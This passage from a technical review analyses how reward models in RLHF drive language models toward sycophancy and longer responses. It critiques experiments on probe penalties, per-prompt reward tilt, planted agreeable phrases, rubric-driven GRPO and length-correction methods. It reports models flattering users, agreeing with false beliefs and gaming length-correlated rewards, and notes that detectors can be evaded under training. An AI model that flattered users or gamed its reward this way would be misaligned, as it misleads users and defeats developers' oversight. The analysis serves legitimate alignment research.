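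When best-of-n sampling used the surrogate reward with UltraRM, the positivity gap fell as n grew instead of rising. With Starling-RM, the gap fell under both rewards, but faster under the surrogate. As with the debiased version of Claude 2's reward model, such a reduction does not by itself show that the original reward was at fault. The evidence against UltraRM is that the gap rose under its unmodified scores.

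It is less certain that the probe detects sycophancy itself. In the training examples about poems, the sycophantic comments praised a liked poem or criticized a disliked one, and the others were more neutral, so a probe could separate them by recognizing strong language. Penalizing strong language would also shrink the gap, but by making all the comments blander. The method of setting λ has a related problem, because without a stated opinion a comment has nothing to flatter, so the variation in S must come from something else, such as tone.

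Papadatos and Freedman offer a word-by-word example as evidence that the probe works. In an answer about staying true to one's values, the probe gave its lowest sycophancy scores to words such as "authenticity" and "integrity". This is weak support, since a flattering answer could use the same words.

They did not train a policy on the surrogate reward, and reinforcement learning could gradually find flattering responses that the probe misses. Shapira and colleagues raise the same concern about any automatic detector of agreement. Their own minimal correction is narrower, because it penalizes agreement only when the user holds a false belief.

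### Reward tilt on individual prompts

The poem experiments give one average for each reward model and value of n. Shapira and colleagues instead measured the reward tilt toward agreement for each prompt.

They used factual questions from Sharma and colleagues' tests, where the user tentatively suggests an answer or challenges the assistant's. For each prompt they generated 128 responses, half from a model told to support the user's view and never admit that it could be wrong, and half from the same model told to put accuracy first. This gave them 64 responses of each kind even on prompts where a policy would almost always agree with the user or almost always correct them. They repeated the process with a second model to check that the results did not depend on one model's writing.

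Three public reward models scored the responses: DeBERTa-v3 (about 0.4 billion parameters), OpenLLaMA-3B RM and Beaver-7B. Shapira and colleagues tested only reward models trained on human comparisons, so the test cannot show whether AI feedback, as used for Starling-RM, produces less tilt toward sycophancy.

The tilt was positive on roughly 30–40% of prompts. This share was similar for all three reward models and across question sets, and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer. Shapira and colleagues call this share a "sycophancy rate", and they use the same term for how often a policy agrees with the user. The 30–40% figure describes the reward models' scores, and a policy could agree with users much more or less often.

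A reward model that scored responses at random would have a positive tilt on about half of the prompts, so the result means these reward models usually favoured correction, with a large minority of exceptions. Some of the exceptions may be sampling error. If scores within each set of 64 have a standard deviation of 1, the measured tilt has a standard error of 0.18, and a prompt with a true tilt of −0.1 would appear positive 29% of the time.

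The choice of prompts may also inflate the figure. The appendix lists 8,339 prompts, and in 1,817 of them the user suggests the correct answer. A positive tilt would be harmless on those prompts because agreement is the right response. The main text describes the prompts as containing false beliefs, so it is unclear whether these 1,817 counted toward the result. In one published example, the question is "What is your favorite color?" and the user suggests blue, which is not a false belief.

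Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that style may also have an influence, and they did not control for the length or tone of the two sets. Instructions to support the user may produce warmer and more confident writing, which a reward model might prefer whether or not it agrees with the user.

### The sign test

Shapira and colleagues next tested whether the tilt predicts the effect of optimization. They split the prompts into positive-tilt and negative-tilt groups, then ran best-of-n on a separate policy, LLaMA3-SFT-v2. As n grew, the selected responses agreed with the user more often on the positive-tilt prompts and less often on the negative-tilt prompts, as their theorem for weak optimization predicts.

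It is not very surprising that the results matched the prediction, because the same reward model measured the tilt and selected the responses. If it scores agreement higher, picking the highest-scoring response will tend to pick agreement. The test could still have failed in two ways. The tilt was measured on responses that other models were instructed to write, so it might not have carried over to the ordinary responses of LLaMA3-SFT-v2. A few unusually high scores for responses of the kind it usually scored lower could also have reversed the direction at larger n. Neither problem was large enough to overturn the pattern.

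The result also eases the concern about style, because the predicted pattern appeared in responses from LLaMA3-SFT-v2, which had no instructions to agree or disagree. Even if a preference for confident writing caused the positive tilt, that preference evidently also favours agreement in ordinary responses, so a developer would still need to deal with it.

To test reinforcement learning, Shapira and colleagues compared LLaMA3-SFT-v2 with a version that other researchers had trained further using PPO. The PPO version agreed with users more often. Their appendix describes splitting this comparison into positive-tilt and negative-tilt prompts, but they report the result only for the full set. They report best-of-n results only for the separate groups. The published results therefore contain no direct comparison between the two optimizers, and the sign test has not been done for reinforcement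 learning.

Even a separate result for each group would not have completed the test, because the PPO policy learned from a different reward model. Yin, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained the policy for *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model*, a study of rewards for short segments of text. They fitted their own reward model to about 700,000 preference comparisons, then ran PPO on UltraFeedback prompts with a KL coefficient of 0.01. Tilts measured with DeBERTa-v3 or Beaver-7B predict this policy's behaviour only to the extent that those models share a bias with its reward model.

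Yin and colleagues released their code and models, so a best-of-n test on their reward model would be possible. PPO maximized the sum of a response's normalized segment scores, so best-of-n would have to rank responses by that sum to optimize the same reward. When the reward model was fitted to preferences, a response's score was instead the average of its segment scores, which can rank responses differently. Suppose one response has 10 segments with a normalized score of 0.5 each and another has 30 segments with 0.3 each. The shorter response has the higher average, but the longer one has the higher sum, 9 against 5.

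### How averages can hide opposite effects

The sign test suggests a reason why studies of sycophancy can appear to conflict. Suppose a policy agrees with mistaken users 30% of the time on every prompt. With one reward model, best-of-16 raises this to 50% on positive-tilt prompts and lowers it to 15% on negative-tilt prompts. Two experimenters use this policy and reward model but choose different questions:

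| Prompts | Agreement at n = 1 | Agreement at n = 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Positive tilt | 30% | 50% |
| Negative tilt | 30% | 15% |
| First experimenter's set, 35% with positive tilt | 30% | 27% |
| Second experimenter's set, 60% with positive tilt | 30% | 36% |

The first experimenter would report that the reward model slightly reduces sycophancy, and the second would report that it increases sycophancy. Both averages are correct, but neither shows that the reward model strongly encourages agreement on some prompts. A developer who saw only the first result might decide that the reward model needed no correction.

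The share of prompts with positive tilt is not enough to predict the average either, because agreement changes more where the tilt is large and where the base policy is undecided. The PPO policy could therefore have become more sycophantic overall even if its reward favoured correction on most prompts. That is one explanation for its higher rate of agreement. A different bias in the reward of Yin and colleagues would explain it equally well, and something in the training procedure might too.

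Differences between prompts may also explain part of the Claude 2 results, in which best-of-n increased feedback sycophancy but reduced answer and mimicry sycophancy. The same reward model can favour agreeing with users about the quality of an argument but correcting them about facts. Sharma and colleagues reported an average for each kind of task, so their results cannot show whether agreement rose on a minority of the factual questions.

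The explanation fits the other conflicts less well. UltraRM and Starling-RM both scored OpenChat-3.5's comments on poems, so a different mix of prompts is unlikely to be the main reason for their opposite results. For Starling-LM, the mix that matters is the one used in training. If Starling-RM favoured agreement on many of those prompts, Starling-LM could have learned to agree more in general, including about poems, even though Starling-RM itself would have selected less flattering comments on them. Measuring whether Starling-RM favours agreement on the training prompts would test this.

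To look for opposite effects within a set of poems, an experimenter would need a slightly different measure of tilt, because a reward model that favors praise will score positive comments higher on every poem, whatever the user thinks of it. The experimenter would measure how much more the model favors positive comments over critical ones when the user likes the poem than when the user dislikes it. For example, if positive comments lead by 0.8 points when the user likes a poem and by 0.5 points when the user dislikes it, only the 0.3-point difference reflects the user's opinion. Calculating this difference for each poem would show whether the model still rewards flattery on some poems even as the average gap shrinks.

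## Correcting the reward while the optimizer stays the same

Experimenters tested the prompted version of Claude 2's reward model and the probe penalty on UltraRM using only best-of-n sampling. The same kind of comparison works with reinforcement learning. An experimenter trains the same base policy twice with the same prompts and algorithm, but corrects the reward for the second run. If the two trained policies differ by more than policies from repeated runs of the same setup do, the change in the reward caused the difference.

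Such a difference does not show that the original reward caused the fault, as with the prompted version of Claude 2's reward model. The correction may have suppressed a habit the base policy already had, so the experimenter also needs to measure that policy before training.

### What else a correction can change

Optimization pressure can change even when the algorithm's settings stay the same. In the earlier example of the user who thinks muscle turns into fat, the ideal optimum at β = 2 agrees with the user 40% of the time. Halving every score has the same effect as halving β and lowers agreement to 29%, even though the reward model still ranks the responses in the same order. A correction that only shrank the scores could therefore be mistaken for one that removed a bias. GRPO avoids this problem because it divides scores by their standard deviation, but reinforcement learning with a fixed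 KL penalty and unscaled rewards does not.

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) edited five reward models to remove various biases, and the edits generally narrowed the gap between the average scores of preferred and rejected responses. A placebo edit, which narrows the gap equally but is otherwise irrelevant, would show how much of an improvement comes from weaker optimization pressure.

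Many corrections also depend on a detector that flags the unwanted feature, and training can find what the detector misses. Shapira and colleagues point out that agreement is often implicit or conveyed by selective framing, which makes soft endorsement hard to distinguish from neutrality. In the muscle example, suppose a detector catches all plain agreement but only half of the polished agreement, and the experimenter subtracts 2 points from every response it flags:

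| Optimization pressure | Agreement without the penalty | Agreement with the penalty | Agreement the detector reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 2 | 40% | 21% | 0.6% |
| β = 4 | 80% | 66% | 0.02% |

The penalty reduces sycophancy somewhat, but evaluating the result with the same detector would make sycophancy seem almost gone. The evaluation therefore requires a separate measure. A mild test such as best-of-4 will not show how accurate the detector remains under longer training.

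### Retraining the reward model

A correction can also go too far. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested reward models on pairs of responses that differed mainly in one feature: length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness or sycophancy. They had a language model rewrite a response to exaggerate the feature, then rewrite the result to remove it, so that both responses in a pair were the model's rewrites. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature. On average, the reward models' choices conflicted with the majority's on 39.4% of pairs.

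They used counterfactual data augmentation to correct four reward models. This method adds artificial training pairs that break the link between a feature and winning. They took pairs in which neither response had the feature, asked GPT-4o to add it to the rejected response, and fine-tuned the reward models to prefer the original winner. The average conflict with human judgment fell to 32.5%. The largest improvements were for vagueness and jargon, at 22.8 and 17.1 points.

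For sycophancy, the conflict rose from 40.6% to 44.4%. The uncorrected reward models already chose the flattering version less often than people did, and the correction widened that gap. The method makes this result more likely because the response with the added feature loses in every new pair, which teaches a reward model to penalize the feature when it only needs to ignore it. The rise is only about four pairs in a hundred, so chance may explain part of it. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, barely changed, so a developer who checked only that benchmark would have missed the increase in conflict.

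Whether a correction goes too far depends on the target. The sycophantic rewrites included gushing praise for an "insightful question", and people preferred them about half the time. A developer who wants to match those preferences should leave some of the flattery alone, but one who wants accurate answers may not care about them. Bharadwaj and colleagues rescored fixed pairs and trained no policy, so their results cannot show whether the original scores had made any chatbot more sycophantic.

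*Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) builds the correction into the reward model's training. A small classifier learns to use the reward model's activations for a pair of responses to identify which one has the unwanted feature. The reward model's loss goes up when the activations make this easy. This is meant to reduce the mutual information between the activations and the feature, which is how much knowing one reveals about the other. Unlike ordinary correlation, mutual information also captures nonlinear relationships.

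To test the method on sycophancy, they planted the phrase "Yes, you are right." in the training data. In one setting, 80% of pairs contained the phrase, and it was on the preferred response in 70% of those pairs. They then measured how often reward models picked the better response in new pairs, with and without the phrase on the worse one. The phrase cut an ordinary reward model's accuracy from 86.4% to 79.7%, but the corrected model's only from 87.2% to 86.2%.

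A second setting suggests some overcorrection too. The phrase again appeared in 80% of pairs, but equally often in preferred and rejected responses, so it carried no information about quality. The corrected model chose the better response in 86.2% of unmodified pairs and in 90.3% of pairs where the worse response contained the phrase. A reward model that ignored the phrase should do about equally well on both, so this one had probably learned to penalize it. Li and colleagues ran PPO against length-corrected reward models, but they tested the sycophancy correction on fixed pairs.

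### A PPO test with a planted phrase

In *Beyond Reward Hacking*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained policies against a reward corrected for sycophancy. Their correction adds a term to the reward model's loss that grows as the scores of sycophantic and non-sycophantic responses become easier to tell apart. The unconditional version compares these scores across all responses, while the conditional version compares them separately among preferred responses and among rejected ones.

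They planted the same phrase, "Yes, you are right.", on the preferred response in 80% of 1,727 training pairs and on the rejected response in the rest. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on this data mixed with ordinary dialogues, trained three kinds of reward model, and ran PPO against each. For every test prompt they drew 50 responses, and counted the prompts for which all 50 contained the phrase. The final column below is a calculation of how often a single response would contain the phrase if the rate were the same on every prompt:

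| Reward model | Prompts where all 50 responses had the phrase | Implied rate per response |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 92.67% | 99.8% |
| Corrected, unconditional | 62.64% | 99.1% |
| Corrected, conditional | 19.78% | 96.8% |

The published measure does not distinguish a policy that has nearly stopped using the phrase from one that has barely changed. The first column of results, an average over three PPO runs, looks like a large improvement, but a policy that used the phrase in 97% of its responses could produce the column's best figure. The actual rates may be much lower, since some prompts could elicit the phrase every time and others hardly ever.

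Calling this sycophancy is also questionable because, in the prompt template that Wang and colleagues give, the user tentatively suggests the correct answer, so "Yes, you are right" is true. The experiment measured a verbal habit that the policy had already learned in supervised fine-tuning, before PPO began. The comparison leaves out the policy at that stage, so the original reward may have strengthened the habit or simply failed to remove it. The experiment still shows that changing the reward alone can change how often a PPO-trained policy produces an agreeable phrase.

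Another experiment by Wang and colleagues shows that a correction can reduce the bias it targets but lower accuracy. They trained models to classify reviews as positive or negative, using data in which every positive review mentioned a particular concept, such as the music in a film. After PPO with the conditional correction, the models relied less on the concept, but their average accuracy on film reviews that mentioned it was 58%, compared with 74% under the original reward and 88% under the unconditional correction. The conditional correction improved accuracy on restaurant and shoe reviews, so the side effect would be hard to predict without running the test.

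### Editing a finished reward model

Fein and colleagues correct reward models without retraining them. They collect the final activations for responses with a feature and for matched responses without it, and subtract one average from the other. Scaled to length 1, the result is a direction p in the space of activations. They then remove that direction from the activations h of every response:

h′ = h − (p·h)p

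The quantity p·h measures how far the activations point along p. In most reward models, the score is a weighted sum of the final activations, w·h, so the score after the edit is

w·h′ = w·h − (w·p)(p·h)

This has the same form as the probe penalty of Papadatos and Freedman, except that they chose the multiplier, while here it is w·p, which the reward model's weights determine. If a direction had no influence on the score, w·p would be 0 and removing the direction would not change the score.

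The edit worked fairly well for simple features. The reward models had given lower scores to answers that began with an expression of doubt, even when the doubt was justified, and removing one direction greatly reduced this penalty. It also weakened a useful preference for stating correct answers directly. Before the edit, when the study's three Skywork reward models could identify the right answer, they scored a direct statement of it above a hedged one at least 91% of the time on each of four sets of questions. After the edit, they did so between 55% and 75% of the time. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 was unchanged at 70.1%, so the side effect again did not show up on a general benchmark.

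To measure sycophancy, Fein and colleagues took questions that each reward model answered correctly without a suggestion from the user, added a suggestion, and recorded how often the reward model favoured the suggested answer. An ideal reward model would score 0% in the first column below and 100% in the second.

| Reward model | Agreed with a wrong suggestion | Agreed with a correct suggestion |
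|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63.3% | 60.2% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43.1% | 84.0% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.7% | 95.9% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58.3% | 99.6% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 30.8% | 89.3% |

The results are inconsistent across models. The last two started from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model, but one followed wrong suggestions nearly twice as often as the other. DeBERTa's results do not look like a preference for agreement. When given a correct suggestion, it abandoned the right answer on about 40% of the questions it had answered correctly without one, which a bonus for agreeing could not cause.

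Fein and colleagues tried removing a direction for agreement, but they could not reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without also losing agreement with correct ones or accepting other trade-offs. If a reward model only added a fixed bonus to any answer that matched the user's, subtracting the bonus would restore the right answer whether the suggestion was correct or wrong, because the reward model scored that answer highest when there was no suggestion. The failure suggests that the direction also carries information that the reward model uses to identify good answers. A more complicated edit might separate that information from the bias.

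Their best-of-n tests of edited reward models covered only length, and they trained no policies. Their benchmark results therefore don't show how a policy would behave if it were trained with reinforcement learning on a reward model edited to reduce sycophancy.

### The smallest sufficient penalty

Shapira and colleagues approach the side effects from the other end, by asking for the least intrusive correction that stops training from increasing sycophancy. Among all policies that agree with a mistaken user no more often than the base policy does, they look for the one closest in KL divergence to the ideal optimum under the original reward. They prove that there is exactly one, and that ordinary reinforcement learning would arrive at it if each agreeing response lost

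λ = max( 0, (1/β) log(m₁/m₀) )

points. As before, m₁ and m₀ are the average exponential weights of agreeing and correcting responses. If corrections already have the larger average weight, the penalty is zero and nothing changes.

In the muscle example at β = 2, m₁ is 11.4 and m₀ is 7.4, so the penalty is 0.22 points. It lowers agreement from 40% to the base policy's 30%. Because the penalty is the same for every agreeing response, it doesn't change their relative weights, and polished agreement still makes up 80% of them, compared with a sixth in the base policy. The corrected policy therefore gives polished agreement 24% of the time, compared with 5% for the base policy. If polished falsehoods persuade more users, the correction could satisfy its constraint while users end up worse informed.

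Best-of-n would give a misleading test of this penalty. The penalty lowers the score for polished agreement from 2.0 to 1.78 points, still well above the 1.0 for a correction, so the ranking stays the same and best-of-16 still agrees 56% of the time. An experimenter who tested the penalty by sampling would conclude that it does nothing. To change the ranking, the penalty would have to exceed 1 point, nearly five times the size that works under reinforcement learning.

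A separate penalty for every prompt is impractical, so Shapira and colleagues also derive a single penalty that keeps average agreement at the base policy's level, though agreement can still rise on some prompts and fall on others. Suppose the base policy agrees 30% of the time on each of two prompts, and m₁/m₀ is 4 on the first and 0.5 on the second. The single penalty that brings the average back to 30% leaves agreement at 49% on the first prompt and 11% on the second.

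Nobody has yet shown that the correction works in practice. Shapira and colleagues describe their work on mitigation as theoretical and did not train a policy with the penalty. They cite the best-of-n results of Papadatos and Freedman as support for the single-penalty version, but those results used a penalty of a different size and an optimizer that responds only to rankings. Training with the penalty would require both a reliable detector of agreement and a way to recognize which prompts contain a false belief. Shapira and colleagues consider it fairly easy to reduce sycophancy once the detector exists, but harder to do so without losing the other benefits of preference training. They leave that test to future work.

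### Meta's paired rubrics

Bhattacharjee and colleagues at Meta trained Llama 3.2 3B with GRPO under 20 pairs of grading instructions, or rubrics. Most of this work lacks such a comparison of different rewards under the same optimizer. The judge, GPT-OSS-120B, scored each response from 1 to 5. In the pair for social harmony, one rubric emphasizes the value and favours responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong", while the opposing rubric favours responses that correct the user despite the friction.

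After 1,000 steps, inappropriate agreement stood at 39.88% under the emphasized rubrics and 36.93% under the opposing ones. The gap was 2.95 percentage points, up from 1.07 at step 250 and 1.66 at step 500. It grew almost linearly and showed no sign of levelling off, so its final size depends on when the team stopped.

All 20 pairs showed a positive gap, which would happen about once in a million if positive and negative gaps were equally likely. A separate run with a neutral judge showed 37.89% inappropriate agreement, so the emphasized rubrics raised it by about 2 points and the opposing ones lowered it by about 1. That split is less certain than the gap, because the neutral figure comes from a single run with a margin of error of about 1.6 points.

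The effect was modest given how bluntly some of the rubrics reward agreement. Under the user compliance rubric, the best responses never push back, yet its gap was only 3.73 points. Supportiveness had the largest gap, at 5.98, though the difference between the two may well be due to chance. One possible reason for the modest effect is the length of training. Each step used 128 responses, eight per prompt, so 1,000 steps covered about 16,000 prompts, roughly half of the training set. Also, when the user was right, a policy could agree without losing points under either rubric.

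A different model from the training judge graded the evaluation responses, using notes on whether each user's claim was valid. It matched the majority verdict of three human labellers on 92% of 299 examples. Because it graded both sets of policies, its errors should mostly cancel, unless it sometimes misclassified a warm tone as agreement, since many of the emphasized rubrics also reward warmth.

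To select values that would show the effect, Bhattacharjee and colleagues began with 3,602 labels for values observed in real conversations and asked Claude 4 Sonnet how likely each was to encourage sycophancy if a judge gave it too much weight. For 200 of the riskier and more common values, they gave Claude 20 pairs of responses and asked which response in each pair a judge who prized the value would prefer. They drew the final 20 values from those for which Claude picked the sycophantic response at least 85% of the time. The experiment therefore shows that a rubric can increase sycophancy, but does not estimate how often ordinary rubrics do.

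Among the 20 randomly chosen values, emphasizing self-expression or context-awareness increased inappropriate agreement, while emphasizing realistic expectations, intellectual objectivity, data responsibility or clinical precision reduced it. These effects match the wording of the published rubrics where the connection is clear. The context-awareness rubric favours answers that align with the user's "evident worldview", and the data-responsibility rubric penalizes validating false information to please the user.

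The paired design establishes that the rubrics caused the gap, but not what GRPO contributed to its growth, since every run used GRPO. The listed settings include no KL penalty, and the team notes that adding one, or using a larger model or another algorithm, might weaken the effect. Best-of-n sampling from the untrained Llama model with the same judges and rubrics would show how much of the gap can come from selection alone.

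### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, because the updated model flattered users. OpenAI partly blamed a reward signal added in the update, which was based on users' feedback on ChatGPT's responses. Shapira and colleagues cite the episode as a reported case of developers giving too much weight to short-term preferences. As in the paired experiment, the reasoning is that the behaviour changed when the reward did, so the reward was responsible.

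The explanation is plausible. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that policies trained on preference data are more sycophantic when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the responses, because someone who holds a misconception will tend to prefer a response that repeats it. ChatGPT's users give this kind of feedback. But the conjecture is untested, and the update was not a controlled comparison. It included other changes, which OpenAI thought might have acted together, and withdrawing it reversed all of them at once.

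If the added signal was responsible, it may have favoured flattery, or it may have diluted another part of the reward that discouraged flattery. Suppose a base policy agrees with a false belief half the time, and the existing reward scores every agreeing response 1.5 points below every correction. At β = 2, the optimal policy agrees 5% of the time. If a new signal that is indifferent to agreement takes half of the weight from the existing reward, the gap shrinks to 0.75 points and agreement rises to 18%, although nothing in the reward favours it. To separate these explanations, a developer could train the same starting policy once with the users' feedback scores and once with those scores shuffled at random among the responses. The shuffled scores would dilute the original reward equally but carry no information about which responses users preferred.

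## Response length: interventions at each stage of training

Response length is easier to study than sycophancy because a program can measure it by counting tokens, without a detector or a judge. In *A Long Way to Go*, the fullest attempt to trace a fault to one part of training, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) changed the preference data, the reward model and PPO separately and recorded how long the trained policies' responses became. Earlier researchers had noticed that responses grew longer after training on human feedback, but had largely dismissed the growth as an artifact of PPO.

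The team used Llama-7B, an open model from early 2023, and three sets of preference comparisons:

- **WebGPT:** about 19,600 human comparisons of long answers to general questions
- **Stack:** 100,000 pairs of answers from the technical forum Stack Exchange, with the more upvoted answer counted as preferred
- **RLCD:** 40,000 pairs of chatbot replies, which a language model wrote under prompts for better and worse answers

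PPO lengthened the average response from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack and from 59 to 94 on RLCD. The tests cut responses off at about 256 tokens, so the Stack figure probably understates the growth. The reward models tended to give longer responses higher scores. Among eight responses to the same prompt, the correlation between score and length averaged 0.72 on WebGPT, 0.55 on Stack and 0.67 on RLCD.

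### How much of the reward gain came from length

PPO might have improved the responses in other ways while making them longer. To check, Singhal and colleagues sorted responses into 20-token length buckets and compared the average score in each bucket before and after PPO. They averaged these differences, weighting each bucket by the number of responses in it, and called the result the non-length reward gain.

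Suppose that before training, 90% of responses are short, with an average score of −0.50, and 10% are long, with an average of 0.30. After training, 10% are short and average −0.45, while 90% are long and average 0.32. The overall average rises by 0.66, from −0.42 to 0.24, but short responses gain only 0.05 and long ones only 0.02. Each length group holds half of the responses from before and after training combined, so the gain not due to length is the average of these two gains, 0.035, or about 5% of the total.

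On WebGPT, the score rose by 0.82, and 0.02 of that gain remained within length buckets. The gain within buckets was 0.48 out of 0.89 on Stack and 0.25 out of 0.94 on RLCD. Few WebGPT or Stack responses had similar lengths before and after PPO, which makes the comparison within buckets less reliable. The team therefore repeated it with a stronger KL penalty, which kept the lengths closer on WebGPT. The score there rose by 0.20, with 0.03 of that gain within buckets.

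This method attributes the effects of anything that accompanies length to length itself. If a longer answer scores higher because it adds a useful example, the method still counts the gain as an effect of length.

It also leaves open whether the reward model or PPO was responsible for the focus on length. A correlation of 0.72 means that length explains about half the variation in WebGPT scores for a given prompt (0.72² = 0.52). If scores and lengths are roughly normally distributed, best-of-n and the ideal optimum would both get about 48% of their reward gain from features other than length, whereas PPO got 2%. The same calculation gives 70% on Stack, where PPO got 53%, and 55% on RLCD, where PPO got 27%.

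This is a rough estimate, and part of the gap may come from noise in the scores that sampling can select for but a policy cannot learn. But writing more raises the score on almost every prompt, so PPO may learn it faster than improvements that differ between prompts.

### A reward that measures only length

Singhal and colleagues then replaced the learned reward with a formula:

reward = 1 − | length / L − 1 |

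The reward is highest when a response has L tokens, where L is 156 for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. For comparison, a baseline method draws eight responses from the starting policy and keeps the longest. Simulated annotators, built from OpenAI models, compared each method's responses with the starting policy's on 500 prompts. The table gives the average length in tokens and the win rate.

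| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, learned reward | 230, 58% | 257, 58% | 94, 63% |
| PPO, length reward | 118, 56% | 252, 59% | 98, 64% |
| PPO, length reward, no KL penalty | 167, 53% | 248, 58% | 163, 51% |
| Longest of eight | 141, 48% | 249, 57% | 117, 52% |

The length reward did as well as the learned reward, within the margin of error, so a higher win rate after PPO is weak evidence that a reward model has learned anything about quality.

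A preference for longer responses among the simulated annotators could explain only part of the pattern. On WebGPT and RLCD, the longest of eight sampled responses were longer than those from PPO with the length reward, yet they won much less often. PPO must have changed something besides length, although its reward depended only on length.

Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty was responsible. The starting policy rarely writes repetitive padding, so padding incurs a large penalty, and the policy can reach the target length with a smaller penalty by adding plausible detail. Without the KL penalty, responses on WebGPT and RLCD became longer but won less often, which supports this explanation.

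Another possibility is that the longest of eight samples is often one that has started to ramble. The two methods also optimized for slightly different goals, because the formula penalizes responses that overshoot the target. The team did not run best-of-8 with the same formula, which would have removed that difference, or PPO with random rewards, which would have shown whether the improvement required a reward for length.

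### Changes to PPO

Keeping the learned reward models fixed, Singhal and colleagues tried four changes to the PPO stage:

- **Stronger KL penalty:** they raised the coefficient from 0.04 to 0.12.
- **Dropping long outputs:** they replaced responses above a length limit with randomly chosen ones from the same batch.
- **Length penalty:** they added (1 − length/N)σ to the reward, where N is roughly the starting policy's average length and σ is the recent standard deviation of the rewards.
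- **Reward scaling:** they subtracted the recent average reward and divided by the recent standard deviation.

The win rates below are against standard PPO, and a run failed if its reward did not rise during training.

| Version | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 100, 42% | 203, 42% | 59, 37% |
| Standard PPO | 230, 50% | 257, 50% | 94, 50% |
| Stronger KL penalty | 120, 45% | 250, 45% | 97, 43% |
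| Long outputs dropped | 127, 48% | Failed | Failed |
| Length penalty | Failed | Failed | 72, 44% |
| Reward scaling | 128, 49% | 249, 46% | 82, 41% |

In all eight successful runs, responses became longer than the starting policy's and earned less reward than under standard PPO. The increase in length varied widely. On WebGPT, standard PPO added 130 tokens and raised the average reward from −0.45 to 0.25. Reward scaling added only 28 tokens and reached −0.05, keeping 57% of the reward gain with 22% of the extra length. Its win rate was almost the same as standard PPO's, so most of the length that standard PPO added on WebGPT was not needed for the improvement.

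These changes may only have reduced the optimization pressure, as Gao and colleagues found for the KL penalty. If responses in the standard run also averaged about 128 tokens when its reward was −0.05, reward scaling had the same effect as stopping early.

### Changes to the data and the reward model

The preference data favored longer responses only slightly. The preferred response was the longer one in 55.7% of WebGPT pairs, 59.6% of Stack pairs and 63.1% of RLCD pairs. WebGPT had the smallest imbalance, yet its reward model had the strongest correlation with length, so the imbalance in the data alone does not explain the size of the reward models' length bias.

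To find out why, the team tracked how confidently a reward model ranked each training pair over several passes through the data. It remained uncertain about most pairs. In most of the pairs it ranked confidently and correctly, the longer response was the preferred one, and most of its confident mistakes came from favouring the longer response. The model may therefore have learned to rely on length from a small number of easy examples.

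Singhal and colleagues tried three remedies. Balancing discards pairs until, for each size of length difference, the longer response is preferred as often as the shorter one. Truncation trains a new reward model on only the pairs that the first one ranked with low confidence, which are about half of the total. Augmentation adds 25% more pairs, in which a rejected response to the right prompt is labeled as better than a response to a different prompt. The team then ran PPO with each of the resulting reward models.

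| Dataset and reward model | Accuracy | Correlation with length | Length after PPO | Wins against standard PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT, original | 61.5% | 0.72 | 230 | 50% |
| WebGPT, balanced | 52.6% | −0.13 | No result | No result |
| WebGPT, truncated | 58.8% | 0.67 | 141 | 44% |
| WebGPT, augmented | 62.5% | 0.35 | 139 | 49% |
| Stack, original | 70.0% | 0.55 | 257 | 50% |
| Stack, balanced | 61.9% | −0.09 | 148 | 57% |
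| Stack, truncated | 59.5% | 0.31 | 244 | 44% |
| Stack, augmented | 72.6% | 0.37 | 256 | 58% |
| RLCD, original | 80.0% | 0.67 | 94 | 50% |
| RLCD, balanced | 73.1% | 0.62 | 82 | 44% |
| RLCD, truncated | 77.2% | 0.57 | 97 | 50% |
| RLCD, augmented | 80.0% | 0.43 | 112 | 44% |

Length balancing worked best on Stack, where PPO produced responses 55 tokens shorter than the starting policy's, and the simulated annotators preferred them to responses from standard PPO. On WebGPT, the reward model trained on balanced data was barely better than chance. The reward model trained on the original data may have learned little except length, although balancing also leaves less data to learn from.

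### Whether the reward model was to blame

Singhal and colleagues concluded that reward models were the main source of the length bias. None of the changes to PPO stopped responses from growing, and length accounted for a similar share of the reward gain in each case. Balancing the Stack data did stop the growth.

The paper's appendix also includes a reward model trained on harmlessness, which had a correlation of about −0.3 with length. PPO against this model did not lengthen responses, so the growth depends on the reward. DPO, which uses neither PPO nor a separate reward model, lengthened responses on all three datasets, for example from 100 to 164 tokens on WebGPT, which suggests that the preference data is a source of the growth.

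The evidence is weaker on how much of the growth in length is due to the reward model. On WebGPT, truncation barely changed the correlation between reward and length, yet responses after PPO shrank from 230 to 141 tokens. Augmentation halved the correlation but shortened responses by only two tokens more than truncation did. On RLCD, the reward model with the lowest correlation produced the longest responses. Some of this may be chance variation between runs. The correlation also does not measure how much an extra token raises the reward, which affects how strongly PPO favors longer responses under a fixed KL penalty.

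On WebGPT, the changes to PPO shortened responses more than the changes to the reward model did. The failed runs are also inconclusive, because if the reward stops rising once long outputs are discouraged, the reward model may favour little except length, or the change may have disrupted training.

The length limit during training may also have contributed. PPO training on WebGPT cut responses off at 156 tokens, so the reward model never scored longer ones during that training. In the tests, the trained policy's responses averaged 230 tokens. The policy may have learned to keep writing up to the limit without learning to stop soon after it.

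Singhal and colleagues did not run best-of-n with the learned rewards, but their figures allow an estimate of the resulting lengths. Choosing the longest of eight WebGPT responses adds 41 tokens. Choosing by a score that has a correlation of 0.72 with length should add about 0.72 times as much, for an average of 130 tokens. The same calculation gives about 228 on Stack and 98 on RLCD. PPO's RLCD responses averaged 94 tokens, so the reward model's preferences are enough to explain that growth. On WebGPT, PPO went 100 tokens beyond the estimate, while even choosing the longest of eight samples would average only 141. Stronger optimization or the length limit could account for the difference.

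### A reward component meant to capture only length

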